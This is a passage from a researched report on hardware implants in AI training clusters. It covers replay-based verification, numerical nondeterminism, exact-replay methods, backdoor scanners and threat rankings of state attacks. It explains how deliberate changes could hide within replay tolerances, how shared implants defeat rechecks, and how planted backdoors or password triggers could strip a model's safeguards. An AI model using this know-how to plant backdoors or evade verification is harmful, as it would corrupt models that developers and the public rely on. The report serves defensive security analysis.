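A mismatch could come from an ordinary hardware fault rather than an attack. At the rate of hardware corruption Google confirmed in its own training, such faults would affect four or five of the 30,000 rechecked steps, unless monitoring had already caught the faults and the steps had been repeated. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to look for a pattern, such as repeated mismatches involving the same type of part.

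### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing two checkpoints is hard because two healthy machines can get different results from the same calculation. Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point values, which keep only a limited number of digits, and round after most operations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different result.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, in a common sixteen-bit format, of the same numbers producing different sums when added in a different order. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the machine first adds −65,504 and 1, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format cannot store −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

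A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and the split varies between GPUs. Badash and colleagues ran one short calculation, whose exact answer is 0.002, on two types of NVIDIA GPU and got 0.0020 on one and 0 on the other. Chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero, and in whether they round once or twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third.

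These differences grow as training continues. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-weight model on AMD and NVIDIA accelerators, with the same starting weights and data. With the manufacturers' ordinary software and a four-bit number format, the two runs had different losses from the first step onward. The median difference was about 1%, and the largest was 20%.

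The simplest remedy is to accept a replayed checkpoint that is close enough to the original. Shavit described this approach, with a tolerance that depends on the expected noise and the number of steps. However, any tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary rounding differences also allows a small deliberate change.

Small changes can add up without any single segment looking unusual, because each replay starts from the checkpoint that the cluster actually produced, including any earlier tampering. Ordinary rounding differences mostly cancel out over a run, but deliberate changes in a constant direction accumulate.

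A developer could look for tampering by adding up the differences from many replays. If rounding and tampering each moved the weights by one unit per segment, over 300 segments the tampering would add up to 300 units, while the rounding would mostly cancel out and add up to only about 17. But this would work only if the tampering pushed the weights in roughly the same direction each time and the replay machines had no consistent rounding differences of their own.

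### Whether a backdoor could fit inside the tolerance

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted a backdoor during training while keeping every segment within a replay tolerance. There is also no proof that it can't be done. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that "small enough" differences remain harmless when an attacker chooses them.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) contains the closest analysis. In its scheme, a company that trains a model records which way it rounded certain borderline numbers, and an auditor copies those choices. A dishonest company could choose the roundings to suit itself, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that it couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because it could only select from models that correct training might have produced. In their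 tests, the auditor had to follow the company's choice for about 20 to 25 numbers per training step.

This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Twenty binary choices per step allow about a million combinations, and the number multiplies with each additional step. The attacker couldn't try them all, but the theory of small weight changes suggests that an attacker who knew which direction to move the weights wouldn't need to. Srivastava and colleagues themselves leave the question to future research.

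Two studies of finished models reach different conclusions about how much small numerical differences between devices matter. *TAO* (2025) measured typical differences of one part in a million to one part in 100,000 for each operation, and concluded that changing a model's answer within such limits would take many coordinated deviations. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that such differences can matter a great deal, because an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave on one kind of hardware and not on another. Since the attacker must first control the model's weights, this is evidence that tiny errors can activate a backdoor, but not that they can create one.

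The tolerance leaves a gap in the defence, but an implant's designers would still have to work out which changes would have the effect they want, and keep those changes within a limit they might not know.

### Making replay exact

Developers can close the gap by making untampered machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. This is already practical on identical hardware. According to *CRIUgpu* (2025), Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, should produce identical checkpoints when the same job runs twice on the same hardware and software. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for a current version.

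Getting different kinds of hardware to produce identical results is harder. Srivastava and colleagues did the arithmetic at higher precision than the model needed and then rounded, which removes most differences. Differences can remain when a number falls near a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. Recording which way the first GPU rounded lets the second round the same way.

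*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train their 1.6-billion-weight model and published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can rerun a step on a single computer and check that the result matches the published hash.

The newest method, from Rhyner and colleagues, relies on the fact that the order of addition affects a sum only when the machine rounds. If every number in a sum is a whole multiple of the same small unit, and the total stays below about 16.8 million units, a standard 32-bit register holds it exactly. The numbers in four-bit training are so coarse that 99.2% of the results met this condition in a test. The software checks each result for this condition and recomputes the rest exactly.

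| Study | What they trained | Hardware that gave identical results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Image classifier, 23 million weights; fine-tuned language model, 117 million | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus logs of 18 to 91 megabytes per step |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Language model, 1.6 billion weights, 80,957 steps | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time of standard software |
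| Rhyner and colleagues | Language model, 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA accelerators | 12% to 61% more time per step at larger input sizes |

The overhead of exact training has fallen quickly, and at the larger input sizes Rhyner and colleagues' version was at least as fast as ordinary sixteen-bit training. But they used at most four accelerators at a time, and nobody has publicly demonstrated exact replay across manufacturers for a run on tens of thousands. The whole run has to use exact arithmetic, not only the segments that the developer rechecks, so a 12% slowdown would use four times as much extra compute as rechecking 3% of the run.

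Badash and colleagues avoid slowing the main run. They worked out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication circuits round and add, and wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. The program matched every result in their tests on three generations of GPU. It covers only matrix multiplication, so a full replay would also have to reproduce the other operations and the order in which machines combined their gradients. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports similar results for running finished models, and notes that even slow software emulation is practical when only a small random sample is checked.

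With exact replay, a single wrong bit in a rechecked segment would expose tampering. An implant that made tiny errors throughout the run would then be the easiest kind to catch, because rechecking any segment would reveal it.

### When the checking machines have the same implant

If the machines that repeat the calculation have the same implant, they may make the same error, in which case the results will match. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

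Rechecking is much less likely to detect tampering if the checking machines may have the same implant. If a fraction *p* of the segments is altered, and *q* is the chance that a recheck runs on hardware that reproduces the error, only a fraction *p*(1 − *q*) of the rechecks can reveal the tampering. With 1% of the segments altered and 300 rechecked, the chance of detection is 95% if *q* is zero and 26% if *q* is 90%. It is zero if every checking machine has the implant, so buying more machines from the same shipment doesn't help.

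Replay on identical hardware can catch a faulty chip or an implant in a few machines. Its main weakness is that it can't catch a circuit that someone added to the design of every accelerator. An implant that depended on the time or on its place in the cluster might behave differently during the replay, which would expose it, but a developer can't rely on that.

Hardware from another supply chain is therefore a better check for tampering than more copies of the same hardware. The second set of machines can have implants too, because two chips with different implants would still disagree unless the attacker produced the same error in both. Rhyner and colleagues' matching results on AMD and NVIDIA accelerators are valuable for this reason.

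But the two supply chains aren't fully separate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes leading chips for both companies, and only a few firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. Someone who tampered with a shared part might affect both companies' chips. The software that runs the checks could be another shared weakness.

Replaying the training on ordinary processors separates the check further from the cluster. In Donaghy and colleagues' system, one machine can repeat the whole cluster's work in sequence, without using the cluster's network cards. The replay could therefore reveal an altered all-reduce, which comparing the copies of the model can't do.

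Speed limits this approach at frontier scale. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one step with ten million tokens and a trillion weights takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost 17 hours, and a processor a hundred times slower would need about 70 days. A developer could use a diverse set of accelerators for whole steps and slower processors for individual multiplications, but would have to save their inputs.

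In 2023, Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" for repeating the calculations but warned that supply-chain attacks could disable or falsify the monitoring built into the chips. He recommended open designs for the security parts of chips, so that outsiders could look for backdoors, and left a full solution to others. An open design only partly solves the problem, because an inspector must also confirm that the manufactured chip matches it.

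Replay is also harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples. The developer has to save those examples or reproduce the process that generated them. Rhyner and colleagues note that generation and training often run on separate software, and that the two can give different results for the same text even without an attack. This makes replay a weaker check at a stage when a planted behaviour would have to survive little further training.

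### Auditing the finished model

If tampering escapes all these checks, the developer can still look for its effects in the finished model, though ordinary accuracy tests are little help. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a planted trigger made small models agree with users' wrong answers, but their accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed at about 88%.

The largest public effort to find such backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, started in 2020. Competing teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams used two main methods. The first is to look for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast, but works much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become insignificant. The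 second is to work backwards from a model's behaviour to find inputs that could be triggers. This was arguably more successful, but it requires far more computation.

Neither method solved the problem for large language models, which Reese and colleagues call a "security crisis". There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The teams also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An auditor who finds a suspicious trigger therefore can't assume someone planted it.

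Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner that does better on a narrower problem and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three regularities that Microsoft's researchers found in backdoored models. First, the models tend to repeat parts of the poisoned examples when prompted with certain formatting symbols. Second, when the trigger is present, they attend to it almost regardless of the surrounding text, and their output becomes unusually predictable. Third, incomplete versions of the trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

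The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and report few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms.

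The scanner's first step doesn't always produce useful material. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It is also unclear how well the scanner would work on an implant that changed weights directly, since the model might never have seen any poisoned text to repeat. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

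A developer could instead try to catch the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple detector used a model's internal activations to identify when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. Given one normal case and one triggered case, the detector would rank the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and the result may not carry over to a behaviour that developed in some other way.

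These methods make a crude backdoor in a language model much riskier for the attacker than it was a few years ago. None of them can certify that a frontier model is clean, and the cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors suggest that inspecting the weights alone cannot always do so. Published tests also use models far smaller than frontier models, with backdoors that came from training data, not faulty arithmetic.

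A developer that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the behaviour may survive and the repair may damage the model. If the developer kept its checkpoints, it can instead search for the segment of training in which the backdoor appeared. It can test the trigger on a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then on one from the middle of the half in which the backdoor appeared, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, this would take about 14 tests, provided that the behaviour emerged fairly suddenly and then persisted. The developer could replay that segment on different hardware to look for the cause, and restart training from an earlier checkpoint.

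## How threat analysts rank this attack

A state that could hide an implant in a training cluster could also recruit an employee, steal a password or poison public text. Threat analysts compare these options by asking who would want to attack, how much money and effort each route takes, and what the attacker loses if the victim finds out. Their rankings are weaker evidence than experiments because they rest on judgement and there is no confirmed attack on a frontier run to check them against. But experiments leave out motive, money and effort, and sensible attackers may still avoid an attack that works in a laboratory.

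### Why data poisoning ranks first

Banerjee and Aarne name data poisoning as the main route to both sabotage and subversion. They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they think developers would easily detect them. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which anyone inspecting the weights could see, and adding random noise, which makes the loss jump. Developers would notice the jump because they record the loss at each checkpoint they save.

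This is a strong argument against crude tampering, but it doesn't rule out a directed change. The bit flips in DeepVenom and the attack from one pipeline stage by Ersoy and colleagues both planted backdoors while hardly changing how the model handled ordinary inputs, so neither would have shown up as a block of zeros or a jump in the loss.

Banerjee and Aarne also write that verifying weights is much harder during training than afterwards, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. This is in tension with their confidence that weight tampering is easy to spot. Banerjee adds in his separate post that developers may be moving so fast that they skip the checks.

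Banerjee and Aarne worry less about a hardware implant than about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights for the real ones. They recommend that developers sign each checkpoint cryptographically, so that a substitute would fail the signature check. Signing would not help against an implant that changed the weights before the developer signed them.

Their ranking probably holds despite these objections, because poisoning data, unlike editing weights, doesn't require the attacker to know which weights to change. An attacker could also use an implant to poison data, and Banerjee and Aarne list supply-chain compromise among the ways a state could gain access.

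The ranking also leaves out attacks that merely slow development, which are the easiest for an implant to carry out. Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks especially plausible during an intense race between the United States and China.

### Where RAND's experts disagreed

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, assesses hardware supply-chain attacks and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies. The report excludes attacks on a model's integrity, so its ratings measure the difficulty of breaking in and stealing something rather than of corrupting a training run.

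RAND's list includes tampering with GPUs and other equipment. In one example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. States can evidently hide that a product is compromised for far longer than a frontier model stays in use. But Crypto AG's owners controlled how its machines worked, whereas the maker of an accelerator doesn't control what a model learns on it.

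RAND sorts attackers into five categories. The highest covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, and the next covers more routine operations by leading state-backed groups. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and human spies. They also disagreed more about highly capable attackers than about weak ones. Hardware tampering by a state is therefore among the threats they disagreed about most.

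RAND also gives reasons why such estimates may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead, because a state spreads the cost of developing a technique over many operations. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, both physical and digital. One more implant would cost such a programme little, but steering a training run would require model-specific work that isn't needed for spying.

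The experts agreed more readily that insiders are a serious risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. That study is also about theft, but the stolen knowledge could help an implant's designers, who would need to know the model's architecture and training methods. Many employees know these details.

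### Delay and control are different goals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect the threat of sabotage to hold every side back, somewhat as nuclear deterrence does, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

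In their account, states would try covert sabotage before open cyberattacks or missile strikes. A saboteur could use insiders, interfere with chip factories, corrupt weights or gradients, or make GPUs fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that the rival might blame bad luck for a disappointing model. These methods are meant to delay the rival or reduce its capability, and none of them requires the model to behave as the attacker chose.

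In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks will slow American AI development by at least six months. The figure comes from multiplying a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance of a hardware implant must be much smaller.

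A hidden implant is also poorly suited to deterrence. A threat works only if the rival knows about it, and a developer who knows about an implant can look for and remove it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence requires security weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. It leaves the methods they might use as an open research question.

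An implant makes more sense for a state that wants to delay a rival covertly. It only needs to cause disruption, and the victim can't recover the lost months by discovering the implant later. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to invest heavily in sabotage at the time, because there was no urgent race and AI was not yet essential to weapons development. They considered it plausible that AI would soon become central to weapons, and expected states to attempt sabotage if it did.

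A state that wants a controllable model has to keep the attack secret for much longer. The backdoor is useless until someone uses the model where the attacker needs it, so it has to stay hidden through testing, release and perhaps years of use. If the developer finds it before release, the attacker gains nothing and has alerted the victim. The attacker also can't test the trigger until the model becomes available, and a developer may keep its most capable models for internal research.

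A successful attack could bring a large reward. Banerjee suggests that a secret password might remove the safeguards from a highly capable model. Whoever knew the password could use the model to plan attacks or plant backdoors in later models. A state might accept poor odds for that, but it would still prefer the method most likely to work.

In another scenario Delaney describes, a state merely claims to have backdoored a rival's training run. If the rival's government could not rule this out, it might not trust the model with military work. A bare claim is easy to dismiss, but an implant that the rival could find and examine would make it more believable, even if the implant had never changed a weight. The implant would not need to be precise or stay secret for long. The rival could respond by replaying parts of the run on other hardware or by retraining the model.

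### An implant beside the alternatives

There appears to be no public estimate of what an implant in a training cluster would cost, so the ratings in this table are inferences from the experiments, past operations and expert assessments. They assume an attacker with the resources of a major state.

| Route | Cost | Precision | Deniability | Loss if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public text | Very low | Moderate, but filters may remove it | Very good | Almost nothing |
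| Stolen credentials | Low | High while access lasts | Good | Little, since the attacker can steal others |
| Recruited insider | Low to moderate | High, because the insider can see the data and may be able to test the result | Moderate, because the insider may confess | The agent |
| Compromised software | Moderate, and shared across operations | High if the attacker can update it | Good | The vulnerability, and other operations that depend on it |
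| Implant added during shipping | Moderate to high | Low, unless it controls a whole server | Moderate | The implant and access to shipments |
| Circuit added to a chip's design | Very high | Low, and fixed years in advance | Poor, because few organisations could have added it | Access to the supplier and to other buyers of the chip |

For subversion, the biggest difference between an implant and an insider or hacker with continuing access is feedback. The insider or hacker can look at the data, see how the filters work and correct a failed attempt, while an implant behind an air gap usually allows only one attempt.

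The other routes also require fewer resources for sabotage, as ByteDance's allegations against its former intern suggest. An implant might outlast an employee's access, but a saboteur doesn't need long to interrupt a run.

Deniability depends partly on how the attacker recruits insiders. RAND notes that a recruiter can pose as someone else, so an insider who confesses may not know who was behind the operation. If investigators find an implant, they can take it apart and trace who handled the equipment. Banerjee and Aarne expect that a state that gets caught would face diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions.

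A state would also have to weigh other uses for the same access. Banerjee and Aarne write that states have a limited stock of unknown software vulnerabilities and may not want to waste them on low-priority targets. The same reasoning applies more strongly to access to a chip factory, which could support decades of spying. If one customer found a tampered accelerator, others would inspect theirs.

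Another disadvantage of tampering with a chip's design is that a state has to start early and pay for the operation before it knows whether it will need it. If it waits until a race is under way, it will be too late to alter the chips already in use, though it could still recruit insiders, break into networks or intercept shipments.

### When the easier routes are closed

The best reason to take implants seriously is that they may still work against a developer who has shut out other attackers. Most current facilities are not that secure. RAND's highest grade, Security Level 5, is for a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND considered it unachievable in 2024. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such operations.

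Work on Security Level 5 now covers sabotage as well as theft. Nevo, who led RAND's study, includes malicious modification and sabotage among the threats. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists sabotage or poisoning during training among the high-impact events that standards need to address. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

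In this design, machines with access to the weights run only approved, signed code, and nobody enters the protected areas alone. These measures would make hacking and lone insiders much less useful to an attacker. A hardware limit on outgoing data would also prevent anyone from copying out the weights in a reasonable time, but it would not protect against an implant that only corrupts the model.

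The developer still has to buy chips. RAND's benchmark for this level requires hardware that the developer makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible, but acknowledge that the market may not offer them. IAPS warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Nevo wants the US government to map shipping routes and handling procedures to find places where someone could tamper with equipment.

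Inspection can miss a small number of implants. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 1,000 of them at random. If ten contain implants, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 10%. If 1,000 contain implants, the chance is more than 99.9%, although the inspectors would still have to recognise the implants. Thiergart and colleagues' acceptance tests check that security features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned code. A malicious circuit could leave those features intact, so the researchers also call for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests.

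Better protection for finished models could make training a more attractive target. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes Security Level 5 facilities that developers could build today, with proven technology, to run trained models. Hardware attacks on finished models, like the one in the Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration, would be harder in these facilities. But a backdoor planted during training would enter one inside the model's weights.

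This case is stronger for sabotage than for subversion, because even the most secure laboratory needs outside data as well as outside chips. Thiergart and colleagues require laboratories to isolate and screen incoming data, but they consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Someone who wants a backdoor might therefore still find it easier to poison text than to use an implant.

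An implant could still help poisoned data escape one promising check. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would appear if the data contained the trigger. But the check would find nothing if an implant had inserted the poisoned text after the data left storage, because the copy would not contain the trigger.
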